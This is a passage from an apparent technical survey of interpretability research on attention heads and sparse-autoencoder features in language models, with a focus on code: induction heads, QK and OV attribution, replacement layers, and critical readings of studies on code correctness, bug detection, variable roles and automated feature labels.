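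Head 10.2 both copies digits and helps complete web addresses, and its ablation test depends less on such choices. Each digit prompt contains a noun and a digit, then some filler, then the noun again, so the digit should come next. The other prompts are shortened Twitter addresses ending in a random string.

Exact induction would solve the digit prompts, because the noun has already appeared with the digit after it. It can't predict a new random string, so there the head probably helps the model recognise what kind of characters to expect. As an example of a head that both copies and does something else, head 10.2 is therefore better tested than head 1.6 of GELU-2L. However, head 10.2's second role concerns web addresses, and the test removed the whole head rather than a single feature. The researchers also tried to confirm the roles of other heads on real text, but the results were messier.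 Their first description was often too broad, such as "succession" for a head that handled only whole numbers.

### Code features in a model of web text

Kissane and colleagues trained the GPT-2 Small autoencoders on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, so these dictionaries had little source code to learn from. The samples of 30 features also provide almost no evidence about code. If 1% of a layer's live features were for code, a random sample of 30 would have a 74% chance of containing none.

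Neuronpedia lists a feature in layer 5 for the structure of functions and code blocks and another in layer 9 for JavaScript syntax. Language models generated the labels, and three examples from the early layers suggest treating them with caution.

A layer 2 feature is labeled "mathematical expressions and code snippets". According to Neuronpedia, it raises the logits of closing parentheses and lowers those of several tokens that contain opening brackets. The feature therefore has an interpretable effect on next-token prediction by the model's third layer, and it doesn't look like induction. The raised tokens include a question mark or exclamation mark followed by a closing parenthesis, which is common in prose and rare in code, so "a closing parenthesis comes next" is probably a better label. Comparing the feature's activations after open parentheses in prose and in code would test this.

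Neuronpedia labels one layer 3 feature "HTML tags and formatting elements", but nearly all of its top tokens contain a closing square bracket. Array indexing or forum markup would fit these tokens better, since HTML tags end in an angle bracket. Another layer 3 feature, labeled "elements of programming syntax and structure", promotes a mixture of punctuation and fragments such as "obl" and "erker". These tokens don't support the label, but they are only weak evidence against it because layer 3 is far from the output.

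The survey's method would probably have missed all three features. No head has a share above 0.19 in any of them, and the largest share in the HTML feature is 0.10, close to the 0.083 each head would have if the shares were equal. That feature is also active on only 0.008% of tokens, or about 380 of the 4.7 million used for its dashboard. To find out whether early heads in a model like this have a Python counterpart to "the token after 'S'", researchers would need to train the autoencoders on source code, or at least sample them on it, and include features that no single head dominates.

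## Why a head attends: an early head of Claude Haiku 3.5 with three roles

An autoencoder trained on attention head outputs can show what the heads wrote at a position, but not why they attended to the tokens they read from. Direct feature attribution doesn't explain why they attended there either. In *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results from 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic call this their biggest remaining question about attention.

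Where a head attends can be most of the computation. In an example from *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), Claude Haiku 3.5 answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow, and "No" if "red" replaces "yellow". Both answers depend on features at the word "banana", but the difference between them comes from the heads. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and writes a feature for plausible properties. Another group attends when they don't fit, and writes a feature for discordant statements. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the input to these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

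### Attention as a sum of feature pairs

QK attribution splits a head's pre-softmax attention score for an earlier token into contributions from pairs of features. In each pair, one feature is active at the current token and affects the query, and the other is active at the earlier token and affects the key. The features come from a dictionary trained on the residual stream, because the residual stream is the head's input.

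Suppose feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ at the current position $t$, and feature $j$ has activation $c_j$ at the earlier position $s$. Replacing each residual vector with its features gives

$$x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_s = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, c_j \left(d_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_j\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

The coefficient in brackets doesn't depend on the text, so one can compute it in advance for every pair of features, as *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) points out. Friedman and colleagues used the same quantity as the attention score of a rule.

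Take the earlier Python example, in which `max_depth` appears in one line and the next line ends in `max_`. With invented numbers, the score from the last underscore to "depth" might break down like this:

| Feature at the last "_" | Feature at "depth" | Activations | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token is "_" | Previous token is "_" | 2 and 1.5 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Current token is "_" | Part of a Python name | 2 and 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
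| Inside a Python name | Previous token is "_" | 1 and 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Inside a Python name | Part of a Python name | 1 and 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The total for "depth" is 4.6. The variable "level" has no underscore before it, so only its "part of a Python name" feature contributes, giving it a score of 1.0. If the bias and error terms are the same for both tokens, "depth" gets $e^{3.6} \approx 37$ times as much attention as "level". All of that preference comes from exact induction. The 0.8 comes from a looser match between names, which raises both scores equally and would remain if no token matched.

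OV attribution does the same for what the head moves. It pairs a value feature at the earlier token with an output feature at the current one. Kamath and colleagues calculate a head's contribution to such a pair as

$$A_{ts}\; c_v\, a_o \left(d_o^\top W_O W_V\, d_v\right)$$

where $A_{ts}$ is the attention weight, $c_v$ is the activation of the value feature and $a_o$ is that of the output feature. If the attention on "depth" is 0.9, the activations are 2 and 1, and the coefficient is 1.5, the contribution is 2.7. When the strongest pair is "current token is 'depth'" and "'depth' comes next", the head is copying.

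QK attribution explains the score but not the whole attention pattern, because tokens compete in the softmax. A head may attend to "depth" mainly because every other token scored low. Kamath and colleagues can see negative contributions at those other tokens, but have no automatic way to pick out the important ones. Some large terms are also irrelevant because they depend only on the current token, so they add the same amount to every earlier token's score and cancel in the softmax.

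Both attributions also need a trained dictionary, and its errors carry over into the results. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes a way to find query and key features without one.

### Three roles in one early head

HeadVis shows these attributions alongside what a head attends to across ordinary text. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that Neuronpedia now has HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Luger and colleagues' clearest example is an early head in Haiku 3.5 that other researchers thought they already understood.

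Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had found the line width head while studying line breaks for *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. Source code, emails and scanned articles often keep their lines under a fixed width. To predict where a line ends, the model has to count the characters in the line so far and compare the count with the width of earlier lines. The head helps measure a finished line by attending from its newline to the previous newline.

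Luger and colleagues examined a broader range of text to see which tokens the head attends between, and found two more roles. The tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into "1" and a three-digit remainder, and in "1776" the head attends from "776" to "1". The head also links the pieces of long words, for example by attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". They say the three roles account for most of the examples they read, but give no count.

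A head might treat different tokens alike, so different tokens don't always mean different roles. To check whether this head did, the researchers collected its query, key and output vectors for the token pairs that gave the largest outputs. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Years, word pieces and newlines formed separate clusters in all three sets of vectors. The researchers had assigned each pair to a role using fixed rules about tokens, not by looking at the clusters.

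Luger and colleagues use PCA to generate hypotheses, not to test them, because vectors can differ in ways that don't affect attention. In this head, years and word pieces could be a single role, attending from a later piece of something to its first piece, and the query vectors for "776" and "ability" might still form separate clusters because the tokens are different. Using only the largest outputs could also hide weaker roles, as reading only a feature's top snippets can.

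The QK coefficients are better evidence that the years role is separate, because the features with the highest coefficients for a years feature were all about years. Luger and colleagues suggest a more direct test but haven't done it. They would build three heads with one role each and check whether together they reproduce the original head's output.

The description of the years role was also slightly wrong. On individual examples, QK attribution paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits after it, which suggested that the role covered every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers kept the prompt fixed and tried each year in turn, the head attended strongly only from 1000 to 1986. They don't explain the cut-off. A test of 20 years chosen at random from the full range would have had a 77% chance of missing all 13 exceptions.

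Labels for code features could easily have gaps like this. A feature labeled as marking underscores in variable names might activate after "max" and "user" but not after some other common word, and its top snippets would not show the gap. Trying a long list of names in one fixed line of Python would be an easy way to check.

A head can have several roles without being in superposition with other heads, because it can write in many directions and so keep unrelated roles separate by itself. A neuron writes in only one direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its roles apart. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether the line width head keeps its roles separate by itself.

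Heads of this kind also respond to code. Gurnee and colleagues found that some heads which normally attend from one newline to the previous one attend instead to "@@", a marker in files that record changes to source code. In those files, it makes sense to start counting characters after the marker. But inserting "@@" into ordinary prose also diverted the heads' attention and disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, which had a probability of 0.79 before the insertion. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, only a few had a large effect, and most of those looked like code or delimiters, such as "}}" and "||". Gurnee and colleagues don't say whether the head with three roles is among those affected.

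### Matching loosely, copying exactly

Attribution also shows that the rhyming head, which attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", is loose in how it matches tokens. The main query-side feature is an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key-side feature is a newline after an "ee" sound. The OV side copies exactly, as in ordinary induction, so a newline feature at the earlier token makes a newline more likely.

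Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, words with their opposites, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first items of two lists. Heads like these are more typical of the middle layers, while early induction heads often match exact tokens.

Even a seemingly ordinary case of induction can depend on a loose match. When "Aunt" appears again in a text about visiting Aunt Sally, Haiku continues with "Sally". Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they removed the aunt-and-uncle features at "Sally" from the keys of roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt instead.

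With "Aunt Mary Sue", two matches contribute separately. A feature for "Mary" matches a feature for the token after "Mary", as in exact induction, and the aunt-and-uncle features match each other. A head can therefore follow the A-B pattern and a looser rule at once, so sorting whole heads into induction and non-induction won't always work.

It would be more informative to describe the matching and the copying separately. The rhyming head still copies, but a head that attended to `def` and made "self" more likely would not be copying. A low induction pass rate, like those of the three code features in GELU-2L, can't distinguish these two cases.

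### Heads that stayed unclear

Token patterns were much less helpful in the middle layers of Haiku. Earlier work had linked one head to multiple-choice questions, but none appeared among its strongest examples. PCA didn't help either, because the head's vectors formed one continuous cloud.

The attributions look alike for a quiz, a sentiment label and a dialogue, which suggests that this head may have one general role, repeating relevant content. Different features do the matching in each case, so Luger and colleagues checked whether the head treats those features alike. They passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that ended up nearby. The closest ones also concerned relevant content, although they were nearly perpendicular to one another in the residual stream. This supports a single role, but the researchers examined only a handful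 of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test on new text.

Another head attends mostly between places, people and teams. From "Madrid", it attends to Messi rather than Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to a country, although one of the five is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

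The head's weights explain this result. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its cities are somewhat similar, with an average cosine of +0.17. After the head applies its query and key matrices, the cosine is −0.47, compared with about zero for a country and cities elsewhere. The head therefore gives low attention scores to pairs of a country and one of its own cities.

On ordinary text, though, this rule explained only some of the examples. In one, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in a phrase about having a laugh. QK attribution showed a feature for Zambia at "a", which an earlier head had put there after attending to the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia reduced attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, as the rule predicts. But with the other 51 African countries, median attention to "a" was only 0.27, so a mismatch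 between countries doesn't fully account for the original 0.87.

A reader who saw only the tokens could not tell why the head attended to "a". The same problem can arise in code. In the docstring circuit, an early head stores information about an argument name at the comma that follows the name, so a later head that attends to the comma may be retrieving the name and have no role in punctuation. Labels based on token patterns are therefore more reliable for early heads than for later ones, but even an early head can have an exception like the one after 1986.

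### Replacing the attention layer

If one head can have several roles and several heads can share one, better units would be useful. Jermyn and colleagues first tried an attention replacement layer, which has many more heads than the original and learns to produce the same output from the same input. A penalty on the weights keeps each new head simple:

$$\left(\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_* \,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1$$

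The norm here is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Suppose a head implements two unrelated skip-trigrams, each with a norm of 1 in both matrices. With $\beta = 0.75$, the penalty is $(2 \times 2)^{0.75} \approx 2.8$ for the single head and 2 for two separate heads, so training favours splitting them. An induction head with ten matching directions and ten copying directions has a penalty of $100^{0.75} \approx 32$. Splitting it into a separate head for each combination would raise the penalty to 100, so it remains a single head.

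Some of the new heads implemented particular skip-trigrams or appeared to do induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. The method was hard to scale to large numbers of heads and involved many design choices, with no clear measure for comparing them. Jermyn and colleagues think the method could probably work, but not easily.

They then trained multitoken transcoders, which are more limited. Each feature has an encoder at the earlier token, a decoder at the current token, and a fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns that carries it between them. Among 100,000 features on an 18-layer model, they found one that attends to surprising items, including the first place where a repeated pattern in code breaks. They also found groups of features for induction in code and, probably, for predicting delimiters.

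When they restricted each feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. They take this as evidence that features spread across heads. Luger and colleagues are more cautious and say they still have no confirmed example of this in a real language model. Multitoken transcoders also take their attention patterns from the original model, so they can't explain why those patterns arise.

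Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild the head's attention patterns from matched pairs of query and key features. With one direction per feature, they couldn't do this accurately using a reasonable number of active features. Nearly all of the reconstruction came from about a thousand induction features. Some of these matched loosely, for example on surnames or on syllables beginning with C or K.

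He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement layer more successfully. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, they replaced the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000, of which 64 are active on each token. Their examples include one head for "define" and "include" in PHP and another for "public static" in Java. These labels come from automated interpretation. In a separate evaluation, the heads scored about as well as autoencoder features.

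Each new head writes in one direction but still uses 64 dimensions for its queries and keys, because performance fell sharply with fewer. Where it attends can therefore be as hard to explain as before. Luger and colleagues add that methods with one output direction per feature split a general copying role into many small ones. That may partly explain why the GELU-2L autoencoder has hundreds of induction features for a single head.

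*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits the query and key matrices into simple components, without using autoencoders or replacement layers. An attention score is then a sum over pairs of components. In the second layer of the paper's four-layer model, one key component is active mainly on punctuation, brackets and newlines. Together with a query component that is almost always active, it raises attention to these tokens in most of the layer's heads, at distances that vary by head. Someone studying the layer one head at a time could mistake this shared response to syntax for a minor behavior of each head.

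## Features and heads in larger models that write code

Claude Haiku 3.5 can write useful programs, but published studies of its heads mostly concern prose. In open models with billions of parameters, most research on code features has used autoencoders trained on the residual stream, where a feature doesn't belong to any particular head. Other researchers have studied the attention patterns of heads in dedicated code models without training a sparse autoencoder.

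### Predicting whether a program will work

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) looked for features that show whether a model is about to write a correct program. They used the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, and MBPP, a set of about 1,000 short Python problems. Each prompt contains a problem description, three test cases and the comment "# Solution:". A program counts as correct if it passes all three tests.

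The researchers used residual-stream autoencoders from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, instead of training their own. They recorded which features were active at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They dropped features that were active more than 2% of the time on general text, and used half the problems to choose among the remaining features.

To choose a feature that predicts failure, they compared its average activation before failed and successful programs:

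$$t = \frac{\mu_{\text{fail}} - \mu_{\text{pass}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{fail}}^2/N_{\text{fail}} + \sigma_{\text{pass}}^2/N_{\text{pass}}}}$$

The means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ cover only the prompts where the feature is active. Swapping the two means gives the score for a feature that predicts success. Features for steering were chosen with a separation score, which ignores how strongly a feature activates. If a feature is active before 40% of correct programs and 18% of incorrect ones, its separation score for correct programs is $0.40 - 0.18 = 0.22$.

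| Purpose | Layer and feature | Score | Tokens it raises most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict success | 16, no. 14439 | t = 5.09 | No clear pattern |
| Predict failure | 19, no. 5441 | t = 5.68 | Variants of "None", with some foreign words |
| Steer towards correct code | 16, no. 11225 | Separation 0.221 | Spaces, tabs and comment marks |
| Steer towards incorrect code | 25, no. 2853 | Separation 0.201 | Variants of "eight" |

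The t scores are weaker evidence than they appear. With about 16,000 features in each of 26 layers, noise alone would produce a top score between 4 and 5. The formula also counts every prompt in $N$, even those where the feature is inactive, so it overstates the evidence for rarely active features.

The 40% of problems set aside for analysis are a better test. Tahimic and Cheng report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged programs that fail) and recall (the share of failing programs that the feature flags). The failure feature scores 0.821, while the success feature scores 0.504 at flagging correct programs. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model represents incorrect code as a detectable anomaly and has no matching representation of correct code.

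Most of that gap comes from how often the model fails. The reported percentages fit a test set of 388 problems, of which the model solved 116. The failure feature would then have flagged 381 problems, including 113 that the model solved. Flagging every problem would give an F1 of 0.824, slightly better than the feature's. The success feature does beat predicting that the model solves every problem, which would give an F1 of 0.460.

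AUROC, which doesn't depend on the failure rate, is about 0.6 for both features. If we pick one solved and one failed problem at random, each feature ranks them correctly about 60% of the time. The signal is weak and roughly equal in the two directions.

The failure feature's F1 rises to 0.986 when the researchers raise the sampling temperature to 1.4, which makes the model's choice of tokens more random. They take this as evidence that the feature is a stable detector. But more random sampling also produces more programs that fail, and if about 97% of them failed, flagging every program as a failure would score just as well.

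### Steering towards correct code

To test whether the features affect the programs, Tahimic and Cheng added a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream. Steering towards correct code, at a strength of 29, fixed 4.04% of the failed programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. Those percentages are consistent with 11 programs fixed and 17 broken, so the model would have solved six fewer problems. In one repair, a function meant to count characters had returned zero for each one, and steering replaced it with a working loop.

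They suggest steering only when the failure feature predicts an error. At the threshold that gives the F1 of 0.821, the feature flags nearly every problem, so this would differ little from steering on every problem.

The correct-steering feature is hard to name. Its logit weights suggest formatting, but they may miss much of what the feature does because nine more layers follow layer 16, and some of the repaired programs had better algorithms. "Correct code" is not a good name either, because steering with the feature breaks more programs than it fixes.

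Removing the direction had a much larger effect. The researchers changed every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write in that direction, and 83.62% of the correct programs broke. The same operation with a control feature from layer 1 broke 18.97%. Working code turned into comments or empty strings, so the model may need this direction to start writing any code, correct or not.

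The feature used for steering towards incorrect code does not seem to represent incorrect code. It comes from the last layer, where logit weights are most reliable, and it promotes variants of "eight". At a steering strength of 287, the value selected by the search, the model repeatedly wrote the digit 8. Tahimic and Cheng accept that their separation score failed to find a feature for incorrect code.

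### Does the model need to attend to the tests?

The study's evidence about attention comes from the same steering runs. The researchers took the attention weights of all heads in the steered layer at the last token of the prompt. They summed the weights within each part of the prompt and compared the totals with and without steering.

Steering towards correct code raised the share of attention on the test cases by 14.60 percentage points. Steering towards incorrect code lowered it by 12.69 points and raised the share on the "# Solution:" comment by 17.54 points. The share on the problem description fell by less than 8 points in both cases. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that successful code generation depends on attending to the test cases, and recommend that prompts prioritise examples over long descriptions.

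The measurements don't support this well. Half the contrast comes from the "eight" feature at a strength that ruins the output. The other half shows that attention moved towards the tests under an intervention that broke more programs than it fixed. A direct check would be to shorten the description or remove some tests and count how many problems the model still solves.

The total across all heads also doesn't show which heads changed. One head could account for most of the 14.60 points, or every head could have shifted a little. The researchers didn't ablate individual heads or use direct feature attribution (DFA) to find out which heads wrote the features, so the study doesn't assign a role to any head.

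### Detecting bugs in Java functions

Features can also be useful for prediction when no one knows what they represent. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) used features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B to tell buggy Java functions from repaired ones. People don't generally use GPT-2 Small to write Java, so its results are a useful comparison.

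The method has three steps.

1. Run the buggy and patched versions of each function through the language model and a public autoencoder.
2. For each feature, average the absolute difference in activation between the two versions, and keep the features with the largest averages.
3. Train a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on those features.

The second step selects features that change, whether or not the direction is consistent. A feature that rises by 2 in half the repairs and falls by 2 in the other half gets the same score as one that rises by 2 every time. Features for common punctuation or string operations could easily score well just because repairs often touch those tokens.

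| Dataset | Bugs | Best F1 | Model that supplied the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitBug-Java | 90 | 0.89 | Gemma 2B |
| Defects4J | 488 | 0.76 | GPT-2 Small |
| HumanEval, with inserted bugs | 162 | 0.67 | Gemma 2B |

Melo and colleagues report that these scores are better than those of GraphCodeBERT and ModernBERT, two transformers they fine-tuned for the task. They also compared the features with simpler classifiers that use token frequencies.

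Half the functions in each dataset are buggy, so calling every function buggy would give an F1 of 0.67, and the best result on HumanEval is no higher than that. The 0.89 on GitBug-Java is well above it, but the test set has only 36 functions, 20% of the dataset. If the classifier was right about 32 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from 74% to 97%. The researchers also tried every layer and several feature counts, and they describe no separate validation set, so the best scores are probably somewhat too high.

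Melo and colleagues interpreted very little of what the classifier used. They show feature 6111 of GPT-2 Small on one function that builds a database address, where it activates strongly around the operations that join strings. They show feature 1987, from layer 0 of Gemma 2B, on one function that chooses between quotation marks, where it activates strongly on the conditional. One snippet per feature is far less evidence than the 20 strongest examples and weaker samples that Kissane and colleagues required. Joining strings and choosing between two values are also common in correct code, and Melo and colleagues warn that the features may reflect superficial patterns in the text.

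The GPT-2 autoencoders read the residual stream, although the researchers at one point describe them as replacing attention layers. The researchers leave studying individual attention heads to future work.

### What a variable does in a program

A label such as "loop variables" can be tested more strictly against an independent definition. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, took their definitions of variable roles from research on how people understand programs. A "gatherer" accumulates values, as in a running total. A "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value so far, and a "one-way flag" has two possible values and changes at most once. The researchers wrote rules that find 11 such roles automatically and applied them to 126,926 files of real code.

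They then looked for these roles in the residual streams of five models, from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 3 12B, using public autoencoders. The main test pairs each variable that has a role with a similar variable that doesn't. Averaged over roles and models, the best single feature had an average precision of 0.72, compared with 0.90 for a linear classifier trained on the full residual vector and 0.50 for guessing. The models therefore contain the information, but one feature rarely captures it.

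A second test changes the program so that a variable loses its role. For a running total, this could mean replacing `total += result` with `total = result`. A feature for the role should respond less to the edited version. Here are three features from layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, with their public labels from Neuronpedia:

| Public label | Role it was chosen to predict | AUROC, similar variables | AUROC, edited programs |
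|---|---|---|---|
| "boolean data types" | One-way flag | 0.949 | 0.354 |
| "highest or lowest extremes" | Most-wanted holder | 0.848 | 0.474 |
| "loop variables and iterators" | Stepper, such as a loop counter | 0.764 | 0.536 |

All three features looked useful in the first test, but their scores fell to about 0.5 or below in the second. The public labels of the first two fit this result fairly well, because a variable is still Boolean after an edit that stops it from being a one-way flag. The second feature also fires on prose about finding the lowest fares. From the first test alone, a researcher could have given these features labels that were much too specific.

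Attention must help represent these roles. In `total += result`, the token "total" comes before the part of the line that shows what happens to it. Vasson and colleagues found that linear classifiers using activations at the variable's name could barely distinguish original programs from edited ones, with accuracies of 0.495 to 0.594. With activations from the end of the statement, the accuracies were 0.790 to 0.915. They didn't identify the heads that move the information there.

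Steering with role features worked poorly. Removing a feature's direction often made the role disappear from the program (in 131 of 187 cases for Gemma 3 12B), but only 15 of those programs passed their tests. The rate of role changes with passing tests was not clearly higher than with random features.

According to Vasson and colleagues, North and colleagues (2025) found that the same attention heads carry information about variable types in three programming languages. If so, these heads have a role in code that goes beyond the syntax of one language, though the finding doesn't come from labelled autoencoder features.

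### Treating attention patterns as images

*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) is the most extensive study of heads in dedicated code models, though it doesn't use features. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues studied StarCoder2, a family of code models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. They chose Java files that were not in the models' training data and hid short stretches of code for the models to fill in.

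Their tool, AP-MAE, is a masked autoencoder. Its input is a head's attention pattern on 256 tokens, treated as a 256 by 256 black-and-white image. The cell in row $t$ and column $s$ shows how much the head attends from token $t$ to token $s$. Unlike a sparse autoencoder trained on attention heads, AP-MAE has no dictionary of features and doesn't take the heads' output vectors as input.

The researchers cut the grid of attention weights into squares of 32 by 32 cells and drop the squares above the diagonal, because a token can't attend to later tokens. They hide half of the remaining squares, and the network learns to fill them in from the visible half. A few tokens usually receive most of the attention, so the researchers first put the weights on a logarithmic scale. Without this step, the network's reconstructions of the hidden squares were corrupted.

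The network learned from 72 million patterns, all from cases where StarCoder2 predicted correctly. The network also worked on models it hadn't been trained on. A version trained on the 3B model had a reconstruction loss of 0.0078 on patterns from the 7B model, compared with 0.0072 for the version trained on the 7B model.

The network represents each visible square as a vector of 512 numbers. It also computes one extra vector of the same length that isn't tied to any square. Katzy and colleagues use this extra vector as a summary of the whole pattern, and group patterns with similar summaries.

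1. They collect 10,000 examples of each of 11 tasks, which include predicting an identifier, a closing bracket or the end of a line. One of the tasks uses random tokens as a control.
2. For each head separately, they compress the summary vectors to eight numbers.
3. They run a clustering algorithm that puts patterns from dense regions into the same group.

The largest model has 1,920 heads, so there are up to 1,920 separate clusterings. Some groups have familiar shapes, such as a vertical line, where many tokens attend to the same earlier token, or a diagonal, where each token attends a fixed distance back. Others contain square blocks that Katzy and colleagues had not seen described before. The blocks didn't appear when the input was random tokens, so they probably depend on some structure in real code.

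These groups are not labels in the sense used for autoencoder features, because the images don't contain the tokens. A diagonal could come from a head that copies a repeated variable name or from one that always looks three tokens back. Katzy and colleagues compare one diagonal pattern to induction, but the image doesn't show whether the tokens it connects fit the A-B pattern. Two heads with identical patterns could also write different information, and AP-MAE would not detect the difference.

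### Do the patterns predict or affect correctness?

For each task, Katzy and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether StarCoder2's answer was correct, using only the group that each head's pattern belonged to. Half the answers were correct, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier's accuracy was between 55% and 60% for identifiers, strings and Boolean values. It was highest, just over 70%, when the 15B model was predicting the end of a line. Java doesn't require line breaks in most places, so that task depends partly on the conventions programmers follow.

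The researchers then used SHAP values to estimate how much each head's pattern pushed the classifier towards "correct" or "incorrect". Only a few heads mattered for each task, and they differed between tasks.

To test whether these heads affect the answers, the researchers set the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero on 1,000 predictions that the model had got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong. On the end-of-line task, the 15B model gained up to 271 correct predictions overall, or 13.6% of the 2,000. The largest gain for strings was 112, with the 3B model. Zeroing too many heads made the model get every prediction wrong. For the 3B model on strings, this happened after zeroing 200 of the heads associated with correct answers, or 100 of those associated with incorrect ones.

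The heads clearly affect the predictions, but the 13.6% depends on the even split between right and wrong answers. Suppose the intervention fixed 300 of the wrong predictions and broke 29 of the right ones, for a net gain of 271. A model that was normally right 80% of the time would improve by 3.7 percentage points. One that was right 95% of the time would get worse by 1.3 points, because it would have far fewer errors to fix than correct answers to lose. The 13.6% is also the best result from many trials, each removing a different number of heads, so it is probably a little high.

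Removing a few of the heads whose patterns predicted a correct answer improved the results, as did removing a few whose patterns predicted an incorrect one. The first result is surprising, because removing those heads should have done harm if they were responsible for the correct answers. A pattern can indicate that the model is likely to succeed, for example because the code is simple, even if the head does not contribute to that success. Katzy and colleagues suggest that removing a few heads resolves a competition between several circuits for the same task, but say that this needs more research. They present AP-MAE as a low-compute way to choose heads for closer study.

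### Autoencoders for attention outputs

That closer study could use autoencoders trained on attention outputs, which now exist for several larger models. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues trained early examples in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, using the joined head outputs, before the output matrix, in five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four of Gemma-7B. Raters judged 342 features from the two models, but these came from attention, MLP and residual-stream autoencoders, and the raters were comparing two autoencoder designs rather than looking for code.

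He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a newer set on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. (This is a different team from the one that replaced the attention layers of Pythia-160M.) They compare their collection with Gemma Scope, its successor Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope:

| Collection | Language models | Attention outputs? | Training text |
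|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Yes | Proprietary |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Yes | Proprietary |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | SlimPajama |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | No, residual stream only | Proprietary |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B | Yes | Educational web pages |

The Qwen3-Instruct autoencoders read the attention output after the output matrix has added the heads together, so the head attribution score doesn't apply. DFA still works, because the sum can be taken apart again:

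$$w_i^\top \sum_k W_O^{(k)} z_k = \sum_k w_i^\top W_O^{(k)} z_k$$

Here $w_i$ is the vector of the feature's encoder weights, and $W_O^{(k)}$ is the part of the output matrix that belongs to head $k$. Each term on the right is one head's contribution to the feature, and it splits further by source token as before.

He et al. found that attention outputs were harder to replace with autoencoder reconstructions than the residual stream or MLP outputs. The reconstructions captured much of the variance in the attention activations, but using them worsened the model's predictions more than replacing the other two sites did. In the 1.7B model, a dictionary of 65,000 features was less stable than one of 16,000. They trained and tested the autoencoders on educational web pages, so their results don't show how well the dictionaries reconstruct attention on source code. They didn't label the attention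 features, and their one case study uses the residual stream to steer the model to refuse requests.

There seems to be no published study that labels attention-output features on code in models of this size, or trains a sparse autoencoder on a dedicated code model such as StarCoder2 or Qwen Coder. The public collections are large, and automated labels for some of their attention features may well mention code, but those labels would not be the kind of evidence that exists for the "board" feature.

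Gemma 2 2B would be a practical model to start with because Gemma Scope includes sparse autoencoders trained on the attention outputs of every layer. The work on variable roles provides programs in which a single edit changes what a variable does. Running DFA on the features that respond to those edits would show which heads and source tokens contribute to their activations.

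## Do the labels survive independent tests?

Public collections contain far more features than people could label by hand, so language models write most of the labels. A label such as "an underscore comes next in a variable name" may fit every example used to write it but still fail on new text. It may also describe a feature that a second autoencoder wouldn't learn.

### Labels written by a language model

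In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a procedure that many later studies use. They record a feature's activations on 10 million tokens and show a language model 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked. The model writes a short label, which a scoring model then uses to make predictions about other snippets. In detection, the scoring model picks out the snippets that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees snippets with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens activate the feature.

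Labels based on only the strongest examples did worse on weaker activations, while labels based on the whole range were sometimes too broad. People rated how well 81 labels fitted particular snippets. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the fuzzing scores and 0.59 with the detection scores.

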